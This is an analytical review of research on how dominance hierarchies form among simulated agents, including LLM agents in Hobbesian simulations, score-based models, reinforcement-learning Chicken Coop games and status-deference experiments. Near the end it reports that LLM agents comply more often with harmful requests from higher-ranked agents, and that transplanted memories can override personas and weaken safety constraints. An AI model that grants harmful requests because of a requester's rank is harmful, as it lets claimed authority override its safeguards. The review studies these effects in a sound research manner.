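The simulation partly resembles Hobbes's account. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* lists among Hobbes's premises that people are roughly equal in strength and ability, and the simulated agents also differ little in strength.

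Agents' submission under attack is consistent with the Hobbesian interpretation. *COVID Lockdowns, Social Distancing, and Fatal Car Crashes*, a study that uses Hobbes to frame its discussion of dangerous driving, quotes his view that "Covenants entred into by fear, in the condition of meer Nature, are obligatory". His example is a man who promises an enemy ransom or service for his life, which is close to what a robbed agent accepts. The same study describes a commonwealth in which citizens owe obligations only to the sovereign, much like the flat structure that the role prompts create.

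Hobbes distinguished a commonwealth that people create by mutual agreement from one that a conqueror acquires by force. The simulation resembles the second kind. Its agents never meet to authorise anyone, and most may come under the final ruler because their previous superior conceded.

The simulation departs from Hobbes in other respects. In Hobbes's account, people put their own preservation first, and fear of violent death drives them to submit. The simulation's prompt places glory above self-preservation and tells agents that they would rather die than suffer slander. Hobbes also held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. In the simulation, this duty never lapses, even though a superior has no action for protecting anyone.

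Hobbes's case for equality also depends partly on alliances. He argues that the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. The simulated agents can do neither, which removes one of the main reasons a strong man can't take over in Hobbes's state of nature.

The simulation's circularity is a more serious problem than any of these differences. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they took the state of nature, the explicit agreements to obey and the consolidation of sovereignty from Hobbes's theory. The simulation can show that these parts work together, but it is not independent evidence that self-interested agents would arrive at them, let alone that people did.

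The authors recognise part of this. They describe the dynamics as structurally but not fully Hobbesian, call their results exploratory, and accept that nine agents fall well short of a complex community. They also say that their numerical traits are one experimental way of shaping behaviour, not a rigorous test of psychological theory. They are bolder in the abstract, where they treat the agreement with Hobbes as a sign that language models can reproduce forces that may shape human societies.

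Their paper also discusses a stricter standard from the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who holds that a simulation can explain a social process only if its result survives reasonable changes to the model and its assumptions can be checked against observation. By this standard he accepts Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation but rejects Robert Axelrod's tournaments on the evolution of cooperation, because variations on Axelrod's model overturn its conclusions. Variations could also overturn the result of *Artificial Leviathan*, because its parameter trials never change the rule that submission is permanent, and the existence of a sole ruler depends on that rule.

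### What a fairer test would change

The most important change would be to make submission revocable. Suppose submissions keep coming at the baseline rate of 0.38 a day, and each subordinate has a daily chance q of becoming independent again. Arrivals and departures balance when

number of subordinates ≈ 0.38 / q

If a submission lasted ten days on average, q would be 0.1 and the group would stay near four subordinates and five independent agents. Longer submissions would bring the group closer to having a single ruler. The agents' choices about when to leave would therefore affect how much power one of them held.

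Subordinates could rebel through the existing fights. A subordinate that challenged its superior every ten days and won half the time would stay subordinate for about 20 days on average. The number of subordinates would then level off between seven and eight, so one agent could still dominate the group for much of the time, although it would keep losing and regaining followers. A sole ruler that lasted when its subordinates could rebel would be much better evidence of a stable hierarchy than a sole ruler whose subordinates could never break free.

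Coalitions would require communication and a rule that lets several agents fight together. They could make a single ruler more or less likely. Weak agents could unite against a ruler, but a superior could also use its followers as an army, which would turn its early success into a real advantage. The references to glory, commonwealths and the right time to concede would also need to be removed from the prompts.

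No one seems to have directly replicated *Artificial Leviathan* on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest variant is by Liu and Xiong (2026), in *MASS*, a system that runs social simulations to produce material for research papers. In a world without a state, leaders emerged from conflict among the agents, and the share of resources spent on conflict fell from about 23 per cent to under 10 per cent. This matches the direction of the earlier result, with newer models.

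But their system steers its agents more heavily. It plans their path to follow the research theme, restricts their choices through institutional, moral and cultural norms, and gives them initial memories from a collection of nearly 300,000 records of social behaviour. The leaders that emerge under these conditions are weak evidence of whether agents would produce them unprompted.

*YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a general-purpose social simulator, includes a scenario on social contract theory that covers Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau. The scenario has government agents from the start, so it can be used to study how individuals and governments interact but not whether a government would arise.

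In another setup, from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery that they can exhaust, and they can change the rules that govern them. Each round they choose their catches, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest setting, the fishery cannot support all five through fishing alone. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down.

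The fishery shows that a severe power over others need not end up with one agent. Expelling a member takes a vote, and an agent that loses one vote may still win the next. The fishery is not a controlled comparison, though, because the task and prompts differ as well as the rules.

Rerunning the original simulation on a current model would show how readily newer models concede and how a ruler treats agents that cannot refuse it. But it would be a poor test of whether agents tend towards a single ruler, because under the same rules any model that conceded occasionally would produce one. A model that consistently gave its most likely answer might produce none, as in the restricted trials.

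## How memory of wins and losses turns into rank

The sole ruler in *Artificial Leviathan* depends on a rule that makes submission permanent. Without such a rule, ranks can still last if the result of one contest affects the next. Simulations differ greatly in how they carry that result forward.

### Winner and loser effects

A winner effect is a rise in an individual's chance of winning because it won recently, and a loser effect is the corresponding fall after a loss. A strong animal keeps winning whether or not its past wins affect it, so a streak of wins doesn't prove a winner effect. Experimenters therefore fix the first result by pairing an animal with a much weaker or stronger opponent, and then test it against a new one. Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, review this work and report that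 loser effects in animals tend to be stronger and last longer than winner effects.

*Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* describes 480 staged contests between fish. Fish that had lost the day before were less likely than fish that had won to threaten or attack a new opponent, and they won fewer of the contests that ended without escalating. A past loss can therefore decide a contest through behaviour alone, because the earlier loser gives way before a fight tests its strength. The previous day's result had more effect on fish that had lost a month earlier than on fish that had won a month earlier.

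Evidence for winner effects in people is mixed. Some studies find them in judo and tennis, but Gee and colleagues found little sign of a consistent effect in online chess. Their data included over 590,000 one-minute games by 36 fairly strong players and over 220,000 by 25 grandmasters. Neither the last game nor the last ten reliably changed a player's chances in the next, although a few individuals did seem more likely to win after wins and lose after losses. Chess players presumably remember losing a minute ago, so remembering a defeat does not automatically produce a loser effect.

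### How a score can turn luck into rank

The simplest models give every agent a score that starts at zero. A win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 1. The chance that agent A beats agent B depends only on the score gap, meaning A's score minus B's:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × score gap))

Two new agents each have an even chance of winning their first fight. The winner's score then becomes 1 and the loser's −1, a gap of 2, which gives the winner a 73 per cent chance of winning again. If it does, the gap grows to 4 and its chance rises to 88 per cent. A third win raises the chance to 95 per cent.

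If the two agents keep fighting indefinitely, the winner of the first fight has about a 70 per cent chance of staying ahead for good, and an agent that wins the first two has a 96 per cent chance. Because the agents start as equals, the result of the first fight is random, but it usually determines which agent dominates the other.

An agent's score also affects its fights with everyone else. If B loses to A and then fights a newcomer, C, the newcomer has a 62 per cent chance of winning. This pushes the group towards a linear hierarchy. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, A's must be above C's, so the model can't sustain a cycle in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Much of the linearity that such a model might appear to explain therefore comes from the assumption that each agent has a single score.

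### When ranks last and when they dissolve

In the model Bonabeau and colleagues proposed in 1995, agents wander over a grid and fight when one tries to enter an occupied square. After each round, the program reduces every agent's score by a fixed fraction μ, so old results count for less and less.

Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, worked out which process wins. Take two agents that fight once a round and use the win formula above. The agent with the higher score is slightly more likely to win, and when the gap is small, a fight widens it by half on average. Forgetting then shrinks it by the fraction μ. The gap therefore grows only if

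1.5 × (1 − μ) > 1

which means that the agents must forget less than a third of their scores between fights. Their equations give these long-run results for the pair:

| Share of score forgotten after each fight | Leader's long-run chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 98% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 40% | 50% (no lasting rank) |

These figures average out luck. At 30 per cent, a few upsets in a row could still make the two agents swap places.

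In a large group, an agent doesn't fight every round. Ranks form only if the share of rounds in which it fights exceeds

ρ = 4μ / (η(1 − μ)(1 + F))

where η is the weight on the score gap (0.5 above) and F is the number of points a loser gives up. If agents forget 10 per cent a round and a loss costs 1 point, they need to fight in at least 44 per cent of rounds. If a loss costs 2 points, 30 per cent is enough. Loser effects that outweigh winner effects, as they seem to in many animals, therefore make hierarchies easier to sustain.

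On the grid, crowding determines how often agents fight. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review, reports as the model's main result that the group stays equal below a critical density and forms ranks above it. In *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph*, Malarz, Stauffer and Kułakowski removed the grid and let any two agents meet. The group still formed a hierarchy when agents forgot past fights slowly and stayed equal when they forgot quickly. When the researchers enlarged the group but kept the total number of fights constant, each agent fought less often, and ranks survived only if agents forgot more slowly.

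Researchers have disagreed about whether the change is sudden. Stauffer reports in *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al* that the original sharp threshold appeared only because scores had not settled, and that inequality rose smoothly once the rules let them settle. He restored a sharp threshold by making score gaps matter more as the group became more unequal. Lacasa and Luque later derived a threshold for the original model. They also showed that a perfectly equal group in Stauffer's version stays equal at any density, so his hierarchies depended on his program favouring inequality in the first ten rounds. Ranks still fade in all these versions when fights are rare.

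A hierarchy can also look stable while it slowly changes into something else. Hickey and Davidsen (2017), in *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, let the winner take a fixed fraction of the loser's status, so beating a high-ranking rival pays more than beating a low-ranking one. The higher-status individual wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (S₂/S₁)^α)

where S₁ is its own status, S₂ is its opponent's, and α sets how strongly status decides fights. At α = 1, an individual with twice its opponent's status wins two fights in three.

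If α is zero or negative, the distribution of status stabilizes. If α is positive, one individual eventually ends up with nearly all the status, even though no rule makes submission permanent. With 100 individuals, a fifth of the loser's status at stake and α = 0.5, this typically takes about 1.3 million fights per individual, according to the formula that Hickey and Davidsen fitted to their simulations. Halving α makes it take about 1,700 times longer. In a simulation that runs for a few weeks of game time, such a group would be indistinguishable from a stable one.

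Hickey and Davidsen object to scores that count wins and losses because real animals have no access to such a tally. An LLM agent with a log of its fights can count its wins and losses, at least for the fights it can still read about.

### Remembering only some opponents

Huang and Wu study a different limit on memory, the number of individuals an agent can recognise. Their agents meet in random pairs and play hawk or dove over a resource worth V. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight at a total cost C that exceeds V.

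Every agent has a place in a fixed rank order, and the convention is to play hawk against lower-ranked opponents and dove against higher-ranked ones. An agent can follow this convention only with opponents it remembers and must treat all others alike. Without any memory, each agent plays hawk with probability V/C, where V is the value of the resource and C is the cost of a fight. If C is twice V, each agent plays hawk half the time, and a quarter of all meetings end in a fight.

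Huang and Wu then look for the structure that wastes the least on fights. For nine agents, their results and conjectures give the following.

| Opponents each agent can remember | Best structure | Pairs with a settled relation, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equality | 0 |
| 1 | One agent above or below all the others | 8 |
| 2 | One at the top, one at the bottom, seven equals between | 15 |
| 3 | Three ranked agents split between top and bottom, six equals between | 21 |
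| 4 or more | A complete line | 36 |

The proof for the last row covers groups of any size. The structures for one and two remembered opponents were confirmed only in groups of five to seven, so those rows are extrapolations for nine agents.

Nine agents can form a linear hierarchy if each can remember four opponents, because an agent can treat everyone it doesn't remember the same way. The agent in the middle remembers the four above it and plays dove against them and hawk against everyone else. Agents nearer the top or bottom need to remember fewer.

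The model explains how much memory a hierarchy requires, but not how agents acquire their ranks. The order exists before the agents play, and Huang and Wu select the structure with the highest total payoff instead of showing that agents would reach it. Without the convention, five agents with one memory slot each can avoid all fights through a structure that contains a cycle. This structure does better than rule by one agent, and the model can't explain why such cycles are rare in nature.

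### What memory did in *Artificial Leviathan*

In *Artificial Leviathan*, an agent's odds of winning a fight depend only on the two agents' strength, which never changes. An agent that has lost ten fights to the same opponent is therefore as likely to win the next one as it was to win the first. But each agent reads about its past fights in its log, so they can change its willingness to resist.

Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, model animals in a similar position. Each animal's fighting ability is constant, but it doesn't know how it compares with the others, so it estimates this from all its earlier fights. Two animals fight at first, and then one persistently plays hawk while the other plays dove. Early fights are worthwhile in this model when they reliably show who is stronger. The agents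 in *Artificial Leviathan* are so evenly matched that a few defeats reveal very little about who is stronger.

Dai and colleagues tested how much the log matters by shortening it from the usual 30 events to 20, 10 and 1, since the model's input limit left little room for a longer one. They describe a depth of 1 as one day's experience. A single ruler took longer to emerge when the memory was shorter. Across 83 runs, the correlation between memory depth and time was −0.38, so depth accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in time. With reduced memory, apparently meaning a depth of 1, a ruler took over 90 days on average to emerge, and at that depth sometimes no ruler emerged.

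Only nine of the 85 runs had a memory shorter than 30 events, three at each setting, and any run that never produced a ruler couldn't be counted in the correlation because it had no time to a ruler. The correlation therefore can't show whether cutting the log from 30 events to 20 makes any difference, or whether nearly all the effect comes from runs with a memory of just one event.

Dai and colleagues suggest that agents with longer memories recognise the advantage of conceding earlier. They also point out, as a more direct explanation, that the prompt tells agents to concede only after many losses to the same opponent, and an agent that remembers one day can't read about many losses. Such agents, they say, keep attacking until they run out of resources and have to concede.

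Even the full log may rarely contain many losses to one opponent. Before a ruler emerged, the average agent took part in about 1.5 events a day, counting its own action and the robberies and trade offers aimed at it. At that rate, 30 events cover about 20 days and 10 events cover about a week. If robbers chose their targets at random, two given agents would on average fight fewer than two times in 20 days, and each would lose to the other less than once.

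An agent would therefore meet the prompt's condition only if the same robber kept coming back. Some of the eight submissions in a typical run may have come from agents that had lost to the robber once or never, which would fit the earlier suggestion that sampling noise produced many of the submissions. Memory could still have made agents somewhat more likely to submit after one or two defeats. Counting in the logs how many times each agent had lost to the same robber before submitting could settle this.

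Longer memory can make LLM agents less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven models in four repeated games, with nine history lengths and 500 rounds per run. Longer histories often made the agents less forgiving and more defensive, until cooperation collapsed, though some combinations of model and game stayed cooperative. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) found that even a minimal memory drastically reduced cooperation among agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. As memory grew, the agents interpreted past events more negatively in their written reasoning.

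Neither study measured rank, and agents in their games could not end a conflict through binding submission, as they can in *Artificial Leviathan*. A longer record of fights may therefore lead to peace under one set of rules and to lasting hostility under another.

#### Erasing the log

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues deleted an agent's memory whenever its role changed. A single ruler then took 36 days to emerge instead of 21. They attribute the delay to agents being unable to use past experience to judge whether resistance would succeed.

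Erasing memory can explain the delay only for some agents. It can't slow the process for an agent that has already submitted and become a subordinate. It matters when a free agent gains its first subordinate, forgets its own defeats and keeps resisting other robbers. Agents also robbed less in these runs, which gave targets fewer chances to concede. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

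#### The wait before the next robbery

The clearest sign of something like a winner effect is that agents robbed again sooner, on average, after a robbery the target did not resist than after one the target resisted. The difference was statistically significant. Dai and colleagues infer that an easy success encourages the robber.

Comparing resisted with unresisted robberies does not separate losses from wins, because a robber that overcomes resistance also wins. The unresisted group also includes superiors robbing their own subordinates, who have no choice. A superior may rob again soon because the next robbery is certain to succeed, whatever it remembers about the last one. A better test would compare free agents after fights they won and fights they lost, because the random draw partly decides who wins.

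### Pecking orders without a rule for rank

Rachum and colleagues found that hierarchies formed among agents that had no instructions about rank, no language and no log. Each agent was a small neural network, trained to favor actions that brought better rewards. Six of these agents played a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the program paired them at random, and each agent chose hawk or dove once.

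| Choices | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Hawk against dove | 5 for the hawk, −2 for the dove |
| Dove against dove | 0 each |
| Hawk against hawk | −10 each |

Each agent saw only an index number identifying its opponent, not past results, scores or other agents' fights. Each agent had its own network, which the program updated after every 512 episodes according to the rewards that agent had received. The researchers trained 300 separate populations.

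The rewards explain why one member of a pair ends up yielding. Against an opponent that plays hawk with probability q, hawk earns 5 − 15q on average and dove earns −2q. Hawk is better if q is below 5/13, or about 38 per cent, and dove is better if q is above that. Suppose agent 1 plays hawk in 45 per cent of their encounters and agent 2 plays it in 30 per cent. Agent 1 then earns more from hawk, and agent 2 earns more from dove. As each shifts towards its better option, the gap widens until agent 1 always plays hawk and agent 2 always plays dove.

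In the four sample populations that Rachum and colleagues detail, every pair met their test for dominance, which requires the proportions of the time that the two agents play hawk against each other to differ by more than 0.55. The agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels, because an agent that dominates three of its five opponents plays hawk in about three fifths of its encounters.

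The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle. Coin flips would have produced a perfectly linear hierarchy in only about 2 per cent of populations.

Which agent got which rank looks arbitrary. If each of the 17 cyclic hierarchies appeared in only one population, the other 283 populations formed linear hierarchies. Choosing at random from the 720 possible linear hierarchies would have given about 234 different ones, and the populations actually produced 231.

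Lines are common even though the game treats every pair separately, probably because each agent uses the same network against all its opponents. Training that makes an agent more hawkish towards one opponent can then make it more hawkish towards others, much as a single score carries a win into the next fight. An agent whose network happened to start out more hawkish would have a similar advantage against every opponent. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* models animal contests in which winner and loser effects arise similarly, because individuals generalise what they learned in their own group to new opponents. In the model, top-ranked animals show winner effects, and low-ranked ones show noticeably stronger loser effects.

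Agents also had to recognize their opponents, because an agent can't reliably yield to a particular opponent if it doesn't know which one it faces. When Rachum and colleagues replaced a growing share of the index numbers with random ones, the differences in aggressiveness within pairs shrank.

#### How a hierarchy passed to newcomers

The researchers then moved some trained agents into populations of untrained ones. Each untrained agent took the index number of an agent from the original population, and the researchers measured how often pairs of untrained agents developed the same relation as the two agents whose numbers they had taken. With two trained agents and four untrained ones, the median match was 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips.

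The experienced agents were never trained on how two newcomers should treat each other. But suppose an experienced agent from the middle of the old order plays dove to whoever holds number 1 and hawk to whoever holds number 4. The newcomer with number 1 then learns to play hawk, and the newcomer with number 4 learns to play dove. If they play the same way against each other, number 1 will dominate number 4, as before. The result therefore supports the idea that agents apply what they learn from one opponent to others.

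Rachum and colleagues describe the experienced agents as enforcing the hierarchy, because when a subordinate plays hawk against its superior, both usually lose 10 points. The superior punishes the subordinate simply by continuing to play the move that has worked in the past, and doesn't need to intend to preserve the order.

Their comparison with animals is less convincing than the experiment itself. In groups of 12 mice and populations of 12 agents, the highest and lowest ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. But the researchers chose a learning rate that made the agents as similar to the mice as possible. In preliminary trials with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. New experience probably overwrote old habits too quickly, much like fast forgetting in the score models.

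*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) reports a similar split with another learning algorithm. Two agents had to reach their targets without colliding, in layouts that favoured neither. Whichever agent happened to find its reward first became the one that went straight ahead, while the other learned to step aside.

These games do give agents a reason to yield, since mutual aggression is harmful to both sides and the rewards favour opposite choices. But the rules don't specify who should yield, and in Chicken Coop they don't require the relations to form a linear hierarchy. This makes Chicken Coop stronger evidence for emergent rank than *Artificial Leviathan*, though the evidence is about agents trained by reward, not language models that read a prompt.

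### Where the memory of rank sits

| | Score models | *Artificial Leviathan* | Chicken Coop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the past | One number per agent | A text log, plus the program's record of who conceded | The weights of each agent's network |
| What a past win can change | The odds of the next fight | The choice to rob, resist or concede | The tendency to play hawk |
| How the past fades | Scores shrink each round | Old events drop out of the log, but submission remains | Further training overwrites it |
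| Effect of wiping one agent's memory | It returns to a score of zero | A free agent may resist longer, but a subordinate stays subordinate | A new network can relearn the rank from the others |

*Artificial Leviathan* is unusual in using both a log and a separate record kept by the program. The log influences when an agent submits, but the program's record keeps the agent subordinate, so it would have to obey even if it had no memory of any defeat. If ranks depended on the log alone, they could disappear once the decisive fights were more than 30 events old, unless new fights or acts of yielding replaced them.

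Text is also much easier to move than learned weights. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments that transplanted memories between LLM agents. In a live simulated world, the recipients disregarded their assigned personas, which suggests that an agent's memories can outweigh its persona. The paper also warns that a safety constraint that holds when an agent is first deployed may weaken as the agent's memory changes.

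To run the test that *Artificial Leviathan* lacks, researchers could give two identical copies of a model the same strength and instructions, write ten defeats into one copy's log and ten victories into the other's, and have both face an unfamiliar opponent. If the copy with the defeats gave way more often, the text alone would have produced a loser effect.

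## How titles and credentials produce deference without a contest

An agent can also defer to a partner just because the partner has a more impressive title, even if the two have never competed. People do this routinely, and sociologists have explained in detail how it happens. Barkett used their account to design an experiment with language models.

### Expectation states theory

*Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971; published as a journal article in 1972) starts from a pattern in earlier research on small groups. In bomber crews, pilots influenced decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong and even when the task had nothing to do with flying.

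Expectation states theory explains deference in steps. Suppose a captain and a sergeant have to solve a kind of puzzle that neither has seen before.

1. They notice that they differ in rank. Rank is a status characteristic, meaning that people value one level above another and associate each level with certain abilities.
2. They treat rank as relevant to the puzzle unless they have a specific reason not to. Berger and colleagues call this the burden of proof assumption.
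3. Both therefore expect the captain to do better.
4. They act on that expectation. The captain gets more chances to speak, makes more suggestions, receives more approval and yields less often in a disagreement.

The expectation then tends to confirm itself. If a group asks the captain more often and judges the captain's ideas more kindly, the captain will seem to contribute more, whether or not the captain is better at puzzles.

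To test the theory, Berger and colleagues recruited 180 Air Force staff sergeants and told each one that an unseen partner was either a captain or an airman third class. The partner was really another sergeant. The two had to judge whether a pattern contained more black or more white, and the patterns were so close to even that neither answer was obvious. Each sergeant chose, saw the partner's supposed choice shown by lights on a console, and then chose again. The experimenters controlled the lights and counted how often sergeants kept their own answer when the partner seemed to disagree.

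| What the sergeant knew | Kept own answer against an airman | Kept own answer against a captain |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's rank | 81% | 75% |
| Rank, and who had the higher test score | 82% | 74% |
| Rank, who had the higher test score, and that such scores predict this skill | 88% | 74% |

Sergeants yielded more to captains in every row. The first row matters most for the burden of proof assumption, because nothing in it connects rank to the task, but its result is the weakest. The 6-point gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. The report also describes a 1968 experiment by Moore that supports the assumption better. Junior college students yielded more to a supposed partner from Stanford than to one from a high school, and to about the same degree whether or not Moore had told them that the better-educated group did better at the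 task.

### Barkett's experiment

In Barkett's version, two model instances separately rate the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then reads its partner's credentials, sees both ratings and gives a final rating. Like the sergeants' instructions, the last prompt describes taking the partner's judgement into account as legitimate and valuable. Barkett counts a model as deferring if its rating moves more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating.

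Some pairs consisted of two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Others matched GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The six conditions gave these results:

| Pair | Titles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
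| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 76% | 75% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that titles matter. The two models are identical, read the same review, and face the same gap between their first ratings. Neither ability nor the size of the disagreement can therefore explain why the junior deferred 35 percentage points more often than the senior. Compared with equal titles, the senior deferred 18 points less often and the junior 15 points more often.

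It is less clear that the models were responding to status. In a pilot, Barkett gave them only credentials of the kind used in studies of people, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience. The gap was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett rewrote the prompts to name a leader and a trainee and to state whose judgement took precedence. The junior then had a partner "whose judgment should be given significant weight", so it was partly following instructions when it moved towards that partner. Barkett accepts this and concludes that the models respond mainly to explicit statements of authority and much less to the social cues that people use.

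### Did ability outweigh titles?

The results don't support Barkett's further conclusion that differences in capability dominate status. On this view, the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable, and a title cannot override it.

When their titles were equal, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1-nano deferred to each other at nearly the same rate, in 78 and 76 per cent of trials. If ability produced a rank order, the weaker model should have deferred clearly more often. Barkett's statistical test does not show this because it covers only the second model in each pair, which deferred in 44 per cent of trials when it was a copy of GPT-4.1-nano and in 78 per cent when it was GPT-3.5-turbo. The first model was GPT-4.1-nano in both conditions, and its rate rose almost as much, from 43 per cent with a copy of itself to 76 per cent with the weaker model, whereas deference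 to ability would have lowered it.

The models also had very little evidence of their partners' ability. The prompts that Barkett prints never name the partner's model, and the only work each model saw from its partner was a single number.

A more likely cause is how often the first ratings differed. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same rating, and a model can't move towards a partner it already agrees with. Barkett's measure counts these trials as showing no deference. Suppose every model defers in 80 per cent of the trials in which the first ratings differ. If copies disagree in 55 per cent of trials and different models in 95 per cent, the overall rates are 44 and 76 per cent, almost exactly what Barkett found, even though ability plays no role in the calculation. Barkett logged every response, so a reanalysis could check this by including only trials in which the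 first ratings differed by a given amount.

Barkett's other evidence is that calling the weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, senior did not reverse the order. It still deferred in 74 per cent of trials. But titles may have had no effect on it, since it deferred in 74 to 78 per cent of trials in all four of its conditions. Titles did affect GPT-4.1-nano. As the senior, it deferred in 24 per cent of trials instead of 43 when its partner was a copy, and in 37 per cent instead of 76 when its partner was GPT-3.5-turbo. Being the junior made it defer more to a copy but not to GPT-3.5-turbo, perhaps because it was already deferring to GPT-3.5-turbo in nearly every trial where the two disagreed.

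None of the six conditions pairs a senior and a junior copy of GPT-3.5-turbo, a test that would show whether that model responds to titles at all. The results show only that one small model is sensitive to titles and another apparently isn't, and that a difference in capability alone did not create a hierarchy.

### What the measure can and cannot detect

The measure records how often a model moves, not how far. A move from 0.80 to 0.82 counts as deference the same as a move from 0.80 to 0.30, so a junior model that made many tiny adjustments would look very deferential while hardly changing its view.

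Some movement towards the partner would also occur by chance, because Barkett ran the models with a setting that lets their answers vary. If a model ignored its partner, a copy of itself, and rated the review again, its old rating, its new rating and the copy's rating would be three random draws from the same distribution. The old rating would fall between the other two a third of the time. In the other two thirds, the new rating would lie on the partner's side of the old one. Leaving aside ties and very small changes, the model would therefore seem to defer in about 67 per cent of trials.

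The models saw their old ratings, so they probably did not start from scratch. Still, the experiment needs a condition in which models can revise their answers without seeing their partner's opinion. Without it, we can't tell whether a senior title makes a model less likely to follow a junior in particular or less likely to change its answer for any reason.

Barkett also reports two sample sizes, 50 trials per condition in the methods chapter and almost 500 in the results. The 35-point gap between senior and junior would be statistically significant with either number, but the junior's 15-point rise would be significant only with the larger one.

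Both models come from OpenAI and are well behind today's best, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave. Barkett adds that both models' training data almost certainly included accounts of the 1972 experiment.

The most important limitation of Barkett's experiment, as a study of hierarchy, is that each pair met only once. Barkett used fresh instances for every review, so no model could build an expectation about its partner or see it confirmed. The sergeants, by contrast, disagreed with the same supposed partner about 38 times. Barkett's experiment tests whether a title affects a single decision, which is only the beginning of the process Berger and colleagues describe.

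### Rank over a whole conversation

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) at the University of North Carolina gave agents jobs and let them talk for up to 15 turns. The jobs came in 14 pairs, including principal and teacher, police captain and lieutenant, and head chef and sous chef. Each agent also had a short personal description, such as a history teacher who sympathises with the Whig party. The standard prompts did not state whose opinion should count for more. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5 per cent of the pairs they checked.

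People with more power tend to say "we" more and "I" less. The researchers first checked six models for the same pattern. GPT-4.1 showed it clearly. Words like "I" made up 2.3 per cent of what its lower-ranked speakers said and 1.7 per cent of what its higher-ranked speakers said, while words like "we" rose from 2.9 to 3.7 per cent. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, the two Llama models showed a much weaker one, and Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3-Med showed none.

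People of lower rank also tend to adapt their style to their partner's. Vijjini and colleagues looked for this in models using eight kinds of common word, such as articles and prepositions. They counted a speaker as adapting on one kind if its use of those words was closer to what was typical of its partner's role than of its own. The four open models adapted on six or seven of the eight kinds, and the GPT models on about four, roughly what chance would give. No model's adaptation differed significantly between ranks.

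Two further experiments tested influence. In one, an agent tried to talk its partner out of an opinion, starting from the opening lines of an existing dialogue. In the other, an agent made a request that a model should refuse, drawn from a collection that includes some as mild as asking for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the attempt succeeded.

| Model | Persuasion by the lower-ranked agent | Persuasion by the higher-ranked agent | Compliance with a lower-ranked requester | Compliance with a higher-ranked requester |
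|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Every model complied with harmful requests more often when they came from the higher-ranked agent. Burton (2026) covered the result in the press in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reporting that hierarchy can make lower-status systems more likely to follow such requests. The effect was small in absolute terms, at 2 to 4 extra cases per hundred requests, but this was an increase of 29 to 61 per cent over the low starting rates, which could matter in a system that handles many requests. Agents still refused a higher-ranked requester about nine times in ten.

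These gaps are hard to interpret because when the researchers reversed the ranks, they changed who received the request as well as who made it. A model playing a teacher might comply more than a model playing a principal no matter who asks. Requests between two teachers or two principals would have separated the effect of the role from the effect of the difference in rank, but the researchers used such pairs only to measure style.

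The judge, GPT-5, is another source of doubt. Its verdicts on compliance matched those of human annotators in 83 per cent of a sample of conversations, and it counted only 5 to 12 per cent of responses as compliant. Random mistakes would not favour one rank over the other, but GPT-5 was also one of the models that deferred to higher rank, and the same tendency in its judging could have exaggerated the gap.

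Vijjini and colleagues also conclude that larger models are better at resisting the influence of rank. In the Qwen family, the persuasion gap shrinks from 4.7 points in the 7B model to 1.8 in the 72B model. The evidence from Llama is less consistent. The 70B model's gap is 1.6 points in the main results, but in a breakdown by stage of the conversation it is more than 5 points at every stage, close to the figure for the 8B model.

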